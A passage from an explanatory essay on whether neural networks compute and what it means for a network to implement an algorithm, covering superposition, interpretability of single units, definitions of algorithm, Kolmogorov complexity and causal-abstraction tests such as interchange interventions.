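In *Some Neural Networks Compute, Others Don't* (2008), Piccinini argues that not every neural network computes. Many do, in the sense that computer scientists use. Some of these compute classically, including ordinary digital computers, which are very large networks of logic gates, while others compute non-classically. Still other networks, perhaps including brains, do not compute at all. A trained network running on a chip involves classical computation at the level of the gates. It does not follow that the continuous system Smolensky takes the program running on the chip to approximate also computes, since computers can simulate systems that do not compute, such as storms.

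When a network does compute, its steps may be more or less general. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, calls a step content-specific if it gives suitable results only because of what its particular inputs and outputs represent. For example, an image classifier can correctly label certain patterns "train" because those patterns tend to come from pictures of trains, but this doesn't determine which patterns it should label "cherry". By contrast, the inference from "all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" works equally well for any other animal and property.

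Shea argues that in basic trained networks, most steps from one pattern of activity to another are content-specific. The arithmetic of a single unit is general, and so are the operations of the computer that runs the network. His example of a more general system is the differentiable neural computer (2016), a network that has a separate memory and uses the same calculation to compare any stored item with the current input. He adds that networks can also learn general computations through training.

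If a network treats every kind of input differently, an exact description of it in terms of concepts may have to be a long list of cases. Shea stops short of calling a whole network a lookup table, because later layers can use the same early result for several purposes. Distributed representation does not by itself make a step content-specific. For example, changing two signs in the four-number code reverses any string of two symbols, whatever the symbols stand for.

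### Whether single units have meanings

Smolensky claimed that single units usually stand for something finer than the concepts people consciously use. One network he discusses turns English verbs into the past tense, and its units stand for features of sound such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". The network represents the word "go" as a large pattern of such features. Later researchers often found it hard to give individual units any single meaning, even a technical one.

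In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to pass many features through fewer units, and found that the networks gave features overlapping patterns if the features were rarely active together. For example, two units can store five features as arrows of length 1 that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. When one feature is active, reading along its own arrow gives 1, reading along the two neighbouring arrows gives about 0.31, and reading along the other two gives about −0.81. An output unit that subtracts 0.31 and turns negative totals into zero responds only to the correct feature. Both units help represent most of the features, so neither has a meaning of its own.

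Superposition became the standard explanation for units that respond to unrelated things. Many researchers stopped trying to interpret units one at a time and instead trained sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break activations down into a larger number of features, few of which are active at once. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that in the layers between a language model's attention steps, describing the model's behaviour took no more of its own units than autoencoder features. About 100 units were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. In a task that required getting from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of units carried the intermediate steps.

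These results concern how few units matter for a task, but those few can still work together as a pattern. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a stronger claim about individual units in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata co-wrote a 2020 paper that made one unit in an image-recognition network famous for responding to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the unit responds to a V-shaped outline that both share. It also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a later revision of the essay makes clear that the unit still detects cats and cars.

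Cammarata also examined language models, and by 2023 had interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 units in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 units. For a newer model, Qwen3-32B, the estimate is about 90%, but this figure counts a unit's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Cammarata calls the examination of Qwen3-32B preliminary, and the blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

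Counting poles separately treats a unit that signals one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative as two poles with one function each. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope* that many recent models need an even finer division. A unit in these models multiplies two numbers, each of which can be positive or negative, and the four sign combinations sometimes have quite different functions. A positive product can come from two positive numbers or two negative ones, so a single pole can cover two of the four combinations.

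A "main job" can also be broad. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* describes one of Cammarata's examples, a unit that responds to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". Cammarata believes units acquire related side jobs like these during training. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's essay defines having a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed to him.

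Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) addresses the narrower question of how often a unit contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time, and finds that this is rare. A unit could still contribute one concept in one sentence and an unrelated concept in another. Someone who knows the context could then say what the unit is doing, but a fixed label for it would sometimes be wrong.

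The two studies from late 2026 weaken the case that networks pack unrelated concepts into each unit arbitrarily. They weaken Smolensky's position less, because a V-shaped outline is much closer to the fine-grained features he expected units to stand for than to the concepts people normally use to tell cats from cars. A unit that is meaningful on its own may also carry further meaning in combination with others. Nanda gives the deliberately absurd example of a unit for pointed objects that, when it fires together with a representation of socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. In the four-number code, no single number identifies the first symbol of every string. The second number, for instance, is 0 for both AA and BB.

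The studies also don't test whether labels for units can support exact rules. Suppose 10,000 units feed into another unit, and replacing each one's activation with what its label predicts changes its contribution by 0.01, up or down at random. These errors partly cancel, but they still typically add up to about 1. If the receiving unit's correct total input is 0.5, an error of that size can easily determine whether it responds at all. Minor functions that the labels leave out can therefore matter a great deal to an exact description, even if they hardly affect the meaning of any one unit.

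If every unit stood for exactly one familiar concept and nothing else, the list of weights would be a complete and precise set of rules about concepts. Smolensky would then be wrong about that network, at least if the rules counted as tractable, though for Qwen3-32B the list would contain about 32 billion numbers.

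## When a description of a computation counts as an algorithm

A list of a network's weights specifies exactly what the network computes, but whether the list counts as an algorithm depends on the definition of "algorithm". The Church-Turing thesis doesn't provide one, because it concerns which functions can be computed, not the different ways of computing them. The logician Yuri Gurevich points out in *Sequential Abstract State Machines Capture Sequential Algorithms* (2000) that Church and Turing defined computable functions, although people often credit them with defining algorithms too.

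A one-tape Turing machine can compute every function that a two-tape machine can, but it can't always carry out the two-tape machine's method at the same speed. Checking for palindromes is an example. A two-tape machine can copy a string to its second tape, then read one copy forwards and the other backwards, in a number of steps proportional to the string's length n. Gurevich (2011) notes in *What is an algorithm?* that a one-tape machine needs at least on the order of n²/log n steps, even if its tape is a grid instead of a strip. For a million symbols, leaving aside constant factors, that is about 50 billion steps, compared with a few million on two tapes.

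### Three ways of finding a common divisor

Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides both of two given numbers. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger. The version in modern textbooks usually divides the larger by the smaller instead and keeps the remainder. A third version keeps the distance from the larger number to the nearest multiple of the smaller, so 100 and 36 give 8, because the multiple of 36 nearest to 100 is 108. All three find that the largest common divisor of 100 and 36 is 4.

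| Version | Numbers produced in turn | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 64, 28, 8, 20, 12, 4, 4 | 7 |
| Remainder | 28, 8, 4, 0 | 4 |
| Nearest multiple | 8, 4, 0 | 3 |

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, find good reasons both for and against counting the subtraction and remainder versions as the same algorithm. The subtraction version is slower, and a child who has not learned division can follow it. But most mathematicians call both versions "the Euclidean algorithm", and they use the same name when they apply the remainder version to polynomials.

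Translating both versions into Turing machines doesn't settle whether they are the same algorithm, because the answer depends on how someone chose to write the numbers. In tally marks, the natural way to find a remainder is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions become the same machine, but in decimal notation with long division they stay different.

### Two definitions

Gurevich's definition covers sequential algorithms, which do a limited amount of work at each step. It has three conditions:

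1. The algorithm has a set of states, some of which are starting states, and a rule that takes each state to the next.
2. Each state is a collection of objects with named functions and relations, such as the whole numbers with the remainder function. The collection and the names stay the same throughout a run, and only the relations among the objects matter, not what the objects are.
3. There is a finite list of expressions such that, if two states agree on the values of all of them, the algorithm makes the same changes to both.

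Gurevich proved that abstract state machines can match any such algorithm step for step. Their programs contain only assignments, "if … then … else", and a way to make several assignments at once. Unlike a Turing machine, an abstract state machine can compute a remainder in one step, because its author chooses which operations to treat as basic.

Under this definition, two algorithms are equivalent only if they have the same states, starting states and steps, so the versions of Euclid's algorithm all count as different algorithms. A program that sets x to 1 and then y to 2 also differs from one that sets y first and then x. Gurevich accepts that this is too strict for some purposes.

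A trained network with a fixed number of units also meets the three conditions. Its activations are the state, each layer is a step, and the weighted sums are the list of expressions. The list of weights is therefore an algorithm under the definition, which has no condition about length or intelligibility that could exclude it.

Moschovakis (2000), in *What Is an Algorithm?*, argues that machines are the wrong kind of object altogether. His main example is mergesort, a method of putting a list in order:

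sort(u) = u, if u has at most one item

sort(u) = merge(sort(first half of u), sort(second half of u)), otherwise

Merging two sorted lists with n items in total takes at most n − 1 comparisons. Mergesort therefore sorts eight items in at most 4 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 7 = 17 comparisons. This bound follows from the equations, whether a machine sorts the first half first, the second half first, or both at once. Any particular machine has to do one of these, and many different machines therefore count equally as mergesort.

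Moschovakis concludes that the algorithm is what the equations define, which he calls a recursor. A recursor consists of functions that define unknowns in terms of the input and each other, plus a function that maps their solution to the output. The functions must be continuous, which means roughly that any finite part of a function's result depends on only a finite part of its arguments. Continuity guarantees a least solution, which contains only what the equations require. One reaches it by starting with nothing defined and applying the equations repeatedly. A recursor is an algorithm relative to some given operations, such as comparing two items, if one can build it from them using certain fixed rules. A machine implements the algorithm if the recursor's computations fit inside the machine's in a standard way.

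Gurevich objects that a recursor leaves out how to calculate. For example, the equations x⁰ = 1 and xʸ⁺¹ = x × xʸ define powers. Applying them once gives x⁰ for every x, a second round gives x¹, and a third gives x². Someone who wants 3² could stop after the third round or wait for the whole infinite table, and the theory doesn't specify which. In *Algorithms vs. Machines*, Gurevich responds to the mergesort example by describing mergesort with a recursive abstract state machine. Moschovakis concedes that his test for sameness is also very strict, since it treats calculating a value twice as a different algorithm from calculating it once and using the result in both places.

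Gurevich doubts that anyone can yet define algorithms in full generality, because people keep inventing new kinds, such as distributed and quantum algorithms. He compares the word "algorithm" to "number", which has come to cover fractions, complex numbers and infinite cardinals.

### Why algorithms are not classes of programs

Another natural view is that an algorithm is a class of equivalent programs. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) traces this view to the computer scientist Robin Milner. Noson Yanofsky developed a version of it in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, using a list of changes to a program that most people would agree leave the algorithm the same. He admits that others might choose a different list.

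Blass and colleagues argue that no equivalence relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm", partly because whether two programs count as the same depends on the purpose. Suppose someone computes f(g(x)) using one program for g and another for f. They can run the first program, store its whole output and then run the second, or they can store almost nothing and rerun the first program whenever the second needs another character of that output. Storing the output can be much faster, but rerunning the program can use much less memory. A programmer working on a tiny device will treat these as different algorithms, while one with a large computer may see them as two versions of the same algorithm.

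Even for one person with one purpose, being the same algorithm may not be an equivalence relation, which requires that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting papers one at a time, and then merging the stacks in pairs. This is mergesort if each stack holds one paper and insertion sort if one stack holds them all, and most people consider those different algorithms. But making the stacks slightly larger hardly seems to change the algorithm, and enough such changes turn mergesort into insertion sort.

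The example resembles the puzzle about when grains of sand become a heap, and people can still usefully distinguish heaps from single grains. It rules out a sharp boundary that matches everyone's intuitions, but people can still draw a boundary for a particular purpose. Later work drops the demand for a single yes-or-no answer. The 2014 paper proposes a family of relations, each capturing sameness to some degree. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), which shares its title with the earlier paper, measures the distance between programs that compute the same function, based on chains of changes that preserve the function. Small changes can add up to a large distance, although someone still has to decide how much each change counts.

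The claim that a trained network "uses long division" is incomplete until someone says which steps have to match and in how much detail.

### Seiller's graphs

In *Mathematical Informatics*, Seiller (2026) replaces equivalence with an ordering. A program in this framework is a graph, which consists of points joined by arrows. The points are stages of control, including a start and an end, and each arrow carries one basic instruction of some machine. For a Turing machine, the instructions include "move right", "write 1" and "read 0". The machine can follow a "read 0" arrow only if it is scanning a 0.

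An algorithm is a finite graph whose arrows are labeled with names of operations instead of machine instructions. In the first version of this definition, the names have no meaning. The second version assigns each name an operation on some kind of data, such as taking the remainder when one whole number is divided by another. The third states only the axioms that the operations must satisfy, so Euclid's algorithm for whole numbers and for polynomials can count as one algorithm.

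A program implements an algorithm if someone can produce the program by gluing, which means choosing a smaller program for each named operation, putting it in place of every arrow with that name, and joining the ends. If the names have meanings, each smaller program must correctly perform its operation.

One program can implement many algorithms at different levels of detail. For example, the remainder version of Euclid's algorithm has an arrow for "z := x mod y". Replacing that arrow with a loop that subtracts y from x until x is smaller than y gives the subtraction version. Every program that implements the subtraction version therefore also implements the remainder version. The reverse is false, because a program may find remainders by long division. In Seiller's ordering, the subtraction version is a refinement of the remainder version.

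Mergesort fits as well. A single arrow can stand for sorting both halves without fixing the order, and algorithms that sort the left half first or both halves at once are refinements of it. This answers Moschovakis's complaint about machines while still using graphs of steps.

Seiller acknowledges that a network's sequence of matrices also fits the definition of an algorithm, but argues that listing them is not informative, because algorithms should be intelligible and easy to communicate. Seiller therefore proposes limiting the algorithm's length relative to the program's. The limit is set by a function f that grows more slowly than n, so that f(n)/n shrinks towards zero. A program of size n has an f-succinct algorithm if it implements some algorithm of size at most f(n). If f is the square root, for example, a program of a million bits has an f-succinct algorithm only if it implements one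 of at most 1,000 bits.

### An algorithm with one arrow

Taken literally, this condition excludes almost nothing. Suppose a graph has a start, an end and one arrow called "do it". Gluing any program in place of the arrow produces that same program, so every program implements this algorithm. The algorithm's size is fixed, so every large enough program has a succinct algorithm as long as f keeps growing. Giving the names meanings doesn't prevent this, because Seiller doesn't limit which operations count as basic, and "compute what this network computes" could be one of them.

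Seiller's main result is that the proportion of programs with succinct algorithms falls to zero as programs get longer. This is false if the one-arrow graph counts as an algorithm, but true if a fixed procedure, such as one particular compiler, has to turn each description into its program. Seiller mentions such a procedure when linking succinct algorithms to Kolmogorov complexity, but does not include it in the definition.

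The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that outputs it and stops. As Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, choosing another programming language changes this length by at most a constant, which depends on the two languages but not on the string. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, but most million-bit strings don't, because there are far more of them than there are short programs.

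Suppose that every string of 1,000 bits is a program, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. The number of descriptions of 500 bits or less is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁵⁰⁰ = 2⁵⁰¹ − 1.

A fixed procedure turns each description into at most one program, and there are fewer than 2⁵⁰¹ descriptions of 500 bits or less. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs that are 1,000 bits long, so fewer than one in 2⁴⁹⁹ of them has a description that short. By the same argument, fewer than one in 512 has a description at least 10 bits shorter than the program.

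But requiring a fixed procedure is too strict, because the description then has to determine every bit of the program, including bits that make no difference. Suppose a network's weights take up 1,000 bits, and the network follows a certain simple rule whenever 100 of those bits have the right values, whatever the other 900 are. Then 2⁹⁰⁰ settings of the weights follow the rule, but by the count above, fewer than one in 2³⁹⁹ of them has a description of 500 bits or less.

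A more sensible requirement would fix a small set of basic operations and leave other details open, as people do when they say that two different programs both use mergesort. This would usually exclude the one-arrow graph. However, a short description could then cover a huge number of programs, so the counting argument would no longer show that programs with short descriptions are rare. Seiller suggests developing a notion of implementation that allows some error, which networks would probably need as well.

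### What the count implies for trained networks

Seiller infers that we should not expect generic settings of a network's weights to have succinct algorithms. This is reasonable for weights picked at random, but a network with random weights usually computes nothing useful. Training selects a tiny, unusual subset of the possible settings, and counting all the settings can't show what that subset is like.

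A trained network can have a short but unhelpful description. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, shogi and Go, learned without any human games. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules of a game and AlphaZero's training method are both simple to describe, yet the resulting networks are large and play better than any person. More generally, a training script, its data and its random seed together determine the weights, provided that the script also fixes the order of every addition. The Kolmogorov complexity of the weights therefore can't be much more than the combined length of the script, data and seed.

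For small networks, the saving can be large. Gomezjurado Gonzalez's network for dividing by 3 has 11 million weights, which take up 352 million bits at 32 bits each. A short program can generate its training examples. If the script and all the software it depends on fitted into one megabyte, the description would be 44 times shorter than the weights. Language models are different because their training text is so long. Even at one bit per token, a trillion tokens take up a trillion bits, while 7 billion 16-bit weights take up 112 billion.

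Even a short training script describes how the weights were produced, not how the network uses them. The network also doesn't generally implement the script in Seiller's sense. Gluing smaller programs into the script, whose steps adjust weights, won't normally produce the network's steps, which multiply activations by those weights.

A network has low Kolmogorov complexity if a fixed procedure can build it from a succinct algorithm, but low complexity doesn't imply that there is a succinct algorithm that explains anything. High complexity doesn't rule out such an algorithm, since the complexity may come from bits that don't matter. No effective procedure can find the shortest description of every string, so failing to find a short one doesn't prove that none exists.

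### Whether training finds short programs

Many researchers suspect that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, works because it finds short programs that explain the data. If so, the networks likely to have a succinct algorithm would be those that do well on new examples.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner of this kind. It predicts using every program that would have produced the data so far, and halves a program's influence for each extra bit of length. A program 10 bits shorter than another has 1,024 times as much influence. No computer can run this method exactly. The hypothesis is that training arrives at similar programs by adjusting weights, without searching through programs one by one.

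One argument that trained networks learn short programs starts from the size of a lookup table. A table for an arbitrary function of 100 yes-or-no inputs needs 2¹⁰⁰ entries, about a million trillion trillion. Networks handle far more inputs than that, so the tasks they learn must have some structure that makes a table unnecessary. Programs have such structure because they build complicated operations out of simple ones and reuse parts, and networks can imitate any circuit of logic gates without becoming much larger than the circuit. Short programs could therefore explain the success of networks, but so could other kinds of structure. For example, similar inputs may usually need similar outputs, and networks may mostly fill in the gaps between training examples.

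More direct evidence comes from small networks that learn to add numbers on a cycle, as on a clock face. Alethea Power and colleagues found in 2022 that such a network can memorise its training examples long before it starts to get new sums right. Its error on the training examples was already close to zero, so a better fit can't explain why it changed its method. A preference for short programs might explain the change, but experiments of this kind often penalise large weights, which is not the same as favouring short programs.

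Some tasks with very short programs count against the simplest form of the hypothesis. Goel and colleagues' rules about odd numbers of 1s take one line to state, yet they are hard to learn through training. A long division program takes only thirty lines, but Qiu and colleagues' network apparently learned a shortcut when it had no written steps to imitate. To be learned, a program must at least be reachable by small improvements as well as short.

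The description also has to run fast enough to be usable. A short program could in principle play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation, but it would never finish a move in practice. AlphaZero's networks are far longer than such a program but far faster. Finzi and colleagues make the same point with the Game of Life. Someone with unlimited time can predict a pattern by applying the game's few rules at every step, but when time is limited it helps to learn the moving shapes that the rules produce and how they interact, which takes a longer program than the rules themselves. They argue that training can therefore put more structure into a network than the process that generated its data contains.

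Epiplexity is a proposed measure of structure in data. It is the information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data within a limit on computing time. The output of a good random-number program has almost no epiplexity, even though the program and its seed are short, because no fast method can find a pattern in the output. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between a network's error curve during training and the curve's final level. This indicates roughly how much structure the network has learned, but not what the structure is or whether a person could follow it.

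Most networks appear disordered inside, but defenders of the hypothesis reply that a program can be hard to see. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor running old video games. They recorded from its transistors and disabled them one at a time, but could not work out how the processor works, even though it runs programs. Their result is a good reason not to conclude too much from a failure to find a program. However, if such failures never count against the hypothesis, it predicts nothing about what researchers will find.

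The hypothesis that networks generalise by learning short programs would gain support if, among networks that fit their training data equally well, those with shorter descriptions reliably did better on new data. It would gain more if researchers kept finding short programs in large, ordinary networks, and those programs correctly predicted both the outputs on new inputs and the effects of changing internal values. It would lose support if networks still generalised well while the best available descriptions grew in proportion to the number of weights, or if success on new inputs depended mainly on how closely they resembled training examples.

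"Short" can also mean short compared with the training data, which is a much weaker claim than short enough to understand. If training a model with 7 billion weights had produced a program a hundred times shorter than the weights, the program would still be about 1.1 billion bits long, or 140 million characters of text, which would fill some 70,000 pages.

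## When a network counts as carrying out a given algorithm

To check whether a network carries out long division, someone has to match its internal states with the quotients and remainders a person would write down. This can be done in many ways, and if any matching is acceptable, almost every system carries out almost every algorithm. Philosophers discussed this problem using rocks and walls as examples before researchers encountered it in neural networks.

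### Rocks and walls

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object carries out every finite automaton that has no inputs. His example was an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, from 12:00 to 12:07. The object could be a rock. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Suppose s1 stands for the states it passes through in the first minute, s2 for those in the second, and so on up to s7. If A means "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B means "s2, s4 or s6", the rock goes through ABABABA, as the automaton should. Other groupings match other automata. John Searle made a similar claim in 1990, that under the right interpretation his wall was running the word processor WordStar.

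Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam had matched only a single run, while an automaton's rules also cover states that the run never reaches. If conditions had been slightly different at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a state on neither list. Chalmers therefore required the mapping to hold for states the system could have been in. Whenever the system is in a state that maps to A, however it got there, it must move to one that maps to B, and likewise for every other rule.

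In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defended a weaker version of Putnam's result, namely that over a limited time every open system goes through the states of a given automaton's run. Chalmers can accept this, since he denies only that matching one run is enough to implement the automaton. Bishop and Chalmers were arguing about minds, but the states a network could have been in clearly matter to someone who wants to predict what it will do with a new input.

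Chalmers found that some odd cases still met his requirement. Suppose one device always outputs 0, keeps a record of all its inputs, and has a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. A second device checks whether its input is prime, then outputs 0 either way. The first device's record determines which stage of the prime test the second device would have reached, so a mapping can pair the first device's states with every stage of the test. Under his requirement, the first device then counts as testing for primes.

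Chalmers's remedy was to split the automaton's state into parts, give each part its own region of the physical system, and require the rules to hold for every combination of parts. A fake implementation would then need every part to keep a record of all the others. With three parts, the records triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. Chalmers thought even these impossibly large fakes showed a gap in his definition. He also suspected that requiring separate regions was too strict. Trained networks support this suspicion, because they often use distributed representations.

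### Swapping values between runs

Nobody can put a rock into a chosen state and watch what follows, but researchers can do this with a network. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal description fits a more detailed one, and it turns Chalmers's reply into a test. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the test with a network that adds three digits. The hypothesis is that the network computes (a + b) + c, so somewhere it should hold a + b. A mapping specifies which activations hold this value and which patterns stand for which number. The test is called an interchange intervention:

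1. Run the network on a first input, such as 1, 2, 3. It answers 6.
2. Run it on a second input, such as 4, 7, 9, and save the activations at the place that supposedly holds a + b.
3. Run it on 1, 2, 3 again, but overwrite the activations at that place with the saved ones and let the later layers continue as usual.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. It now adds 4 + 7 from the second input to 3 from the first, and gives 14. Check whether the network also answers 14.

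The choice of inputs matters because networks that hold different sums can give the same output. In their example, Geiger and colleagues use 4, 5, 6 as the second input, for which the algorithm predicts 12. But a network that holds b + c or a + c at that place would also output 12.

| What the place holds | Answer with 4, 5, 6 as second input | Answer with 4, 7, 9 as second input |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
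| b + c | 12 | 17 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| a only | 9 | 9 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 20 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 6 | 6 |

The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if the two agree after every such swap, for every variable in the algorithm. In general, the condition is

mapping(network's run after a change) = algorithm's run after the matching change.

Three digits give 1,000 possible inputs, so there are a million pairs to test for each variable. For larger tasks, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes any score below 100% as approximate abstraction.

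Real networks can fail the test. Geiger and colleagues trained two language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of words like "every", "some" and "not". One model got 88% right and the other 46%. Swaps showed that the more accurate model partly followed a tree-shaped procedure from logic, which combines the relations between words into relations between phrases. They showed no sign of this procedure in the other model.

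### Looking for a value spread over many units

In Smolensky's four-number code, no group of units holds the first symbol alone. Copying the first two numbers of BA, (4, 2, 3, −1), into AB, (4, −2, 3, 1), gives (4, 2, 3, 1), which doesn't stand for any string. The sums of the first two and last two numbers encode the first symbol, and the differences encode the second. Rewriting both vectors as these sums and differences, copying the sums from BA into AB, and converting back gives (6, 0, 2, 0), the code for BB, as replacing the first symbol should.

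In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) define a system as implementing an algorithm if its states can be translated one-to-one into new coordinates, and separate groups of those coordinates behave like the algorithm's variables. The definition does not specify which translations are allowed.

Taking sums and differences amounts to rotating the axes, apart from a change of scale. A common method, distributed alignment search, looks for a suitable rotation automatically. It starts with a rotation, performs many swaps, and adjusts the rotation whenever the network's output differs from the algorithm's prediction. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) still uses it to look for variables in a Llama language model. The network's weights stay fixed, but the rotation is trained to match the algorithm's predictions, so a good score may result partly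 from the network and partly from this training.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used this method to test for (a + b) + c in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes. Up to layer 4, they could find each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could find only the complete sum. Between those layers, a + b fitted better as an intermediate sum than b + c or a + c, probably because the model processes text from left to right and has no access to c while it processes b. But even a + b was only partly accurate, so the network did not seem to finish one addition before starting the next.

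The hypothesis that some part of the network's state holds the complete sum scored 100% at every layer, even in early layers where the numbers were still separate. Copying enough of the state from the second run is bound to produce the second run's answer, so the hypothesis passes easily because it specifies so little about the steps. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measured both how accurate a description is and how many inputs it covers. They got better results by using different algorithms for different inputs and, for some inputs, claiming no intermediate steps.

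### When the mapping does the computing

A more serious problem is that a mapping can supply steps that the network never takes. Geiger, Harding and Icard show this with a small circuit that takes four bits and outputs 1 if both pairs of bits match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and compares the two results. The circuit instead computes the answer directly from all four bits and stores it as D2. It also stores whether the first pair matches, as D1, but never uses that value.

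No part of the circuit records whether the second pair matches, but a mapping can still recover this because the second pair matches exactly when D1 and D2 are equal. Suppose both pairs match, so D1 and D2 are both 1, and someone swaps in "first pair differs" from another run. In the algorithm, the first pair now differs and the second still matches. Translated back to the circuit, this means D1 must be 0 and D2 must equal D1, so D2 is also 0. The circuit outputs 0, as the algorithm predicts, but the two pairs were compared in the translation, not in the circuit.

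Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that something similar works almost everywhere if the translation can be any one-to-one function, including an arbitrarily non-linear one. Their theorem says that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves it, under five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts can.
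2. Different inputs lead to different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
4. The network is large enough, with enough layers, for the algorithm's variables to fit in order.
5. The network gives the right answers.

The second condition serves much the same purpose as the record of inputs in Chalmers's example. If a layer's activations identify the input, a mapping can compute any variable of any algorithm from them. The third condition then provides a state that leads to whatever answer the algorithm would give after a swap. So Chalmers's requirement about unrealised states, which rules out the rock, rules out little when applied to networks.

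The theorem shows only that such mappings exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to find some by training. They first used a small network that classifies whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. When the mapping was a rotation, scores for the obvious algorithm fell sharply in the third layer. When it was non-linear, itself a network of ten layers, scores were nearly perfect in all three layers. A non-linear mapping scored over 80% even on untrained networks with random weights. But its scores stayed around 50% for an algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else in one step, perhaps because the mapping network was too small.

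The second experiment used language models and sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated. Sutter and colleagues tested models with 31 million to 410 million weights. When the models still had random weights, the mappings reached 100% at every size, including the two smallest, which never learned the task. For the largest model, an eight-layer mapping was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to get the task right around step 3,000. The scores for rotations rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

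This weakens any claim that rests on a high score with a flexible mapping. If the mapping matches the algorithm to the model equally well before and after the model learns the task, the score isn't evidence of what the model learned.

### Many explanations of one small network

Restricting the mapping does not guarantee a single answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or". The network was small enough for them to list the candidate explanations instead of searching for one.

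The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute "exclusive or" perfectly when the rest is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they counted the ways to read every unit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", so that the gates agreed with the activations. They found 535.8 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in reverse, starting from two algorithms for "exclusive or" and looking for units that could hold the intermediate values. For both algorithms, swapping these units' values between inputs always produced the output the algorithm predicted. There were 159 ways to place the algorithms in the network.

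The 159 are stronger evidence than the 45,543, because a reading can fit every normal run and still mispredict a swap. For example, in the six-weight network for "exclusive or", the first hidden unit, h1, is 1 when the answer is 1, and 0 or 2 otherwise, so someone could read h1 as already holding the answer. But if both inputs are 1 and someone replaces h1 with the 1 from another run, the output is 1 − 2 × 1 = −1, not the 1 this reading predicts. A reading that predicts the result of every swap takes h1 to mean "at least one input is 1", h2 to mean "both inputs are 1", and any positive output to mean 1.

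The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median for placements that passed every swap rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits.

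These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they put the same algorithm in different parts of the network, which may just mean that the network stores the same value in two places. Networks that do one tiny task also have a lot of spare capacity, and nobody can list all the explanations for a language model. But two different algorithms fit one network perfectly, so passing every swap is not enough to show that a network runs one algorithm rather than another.

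### Restricting the mapping

The most common reply to the non-linear result is to admit only linear mappings, which include rotations. One reason is that a unit starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so the next layer can easily use any value that is a weighted sum of the current layer's outputs. The comparison of D1 and D2 in the odd circuit is not linear, so this rule would exclude that mapping.

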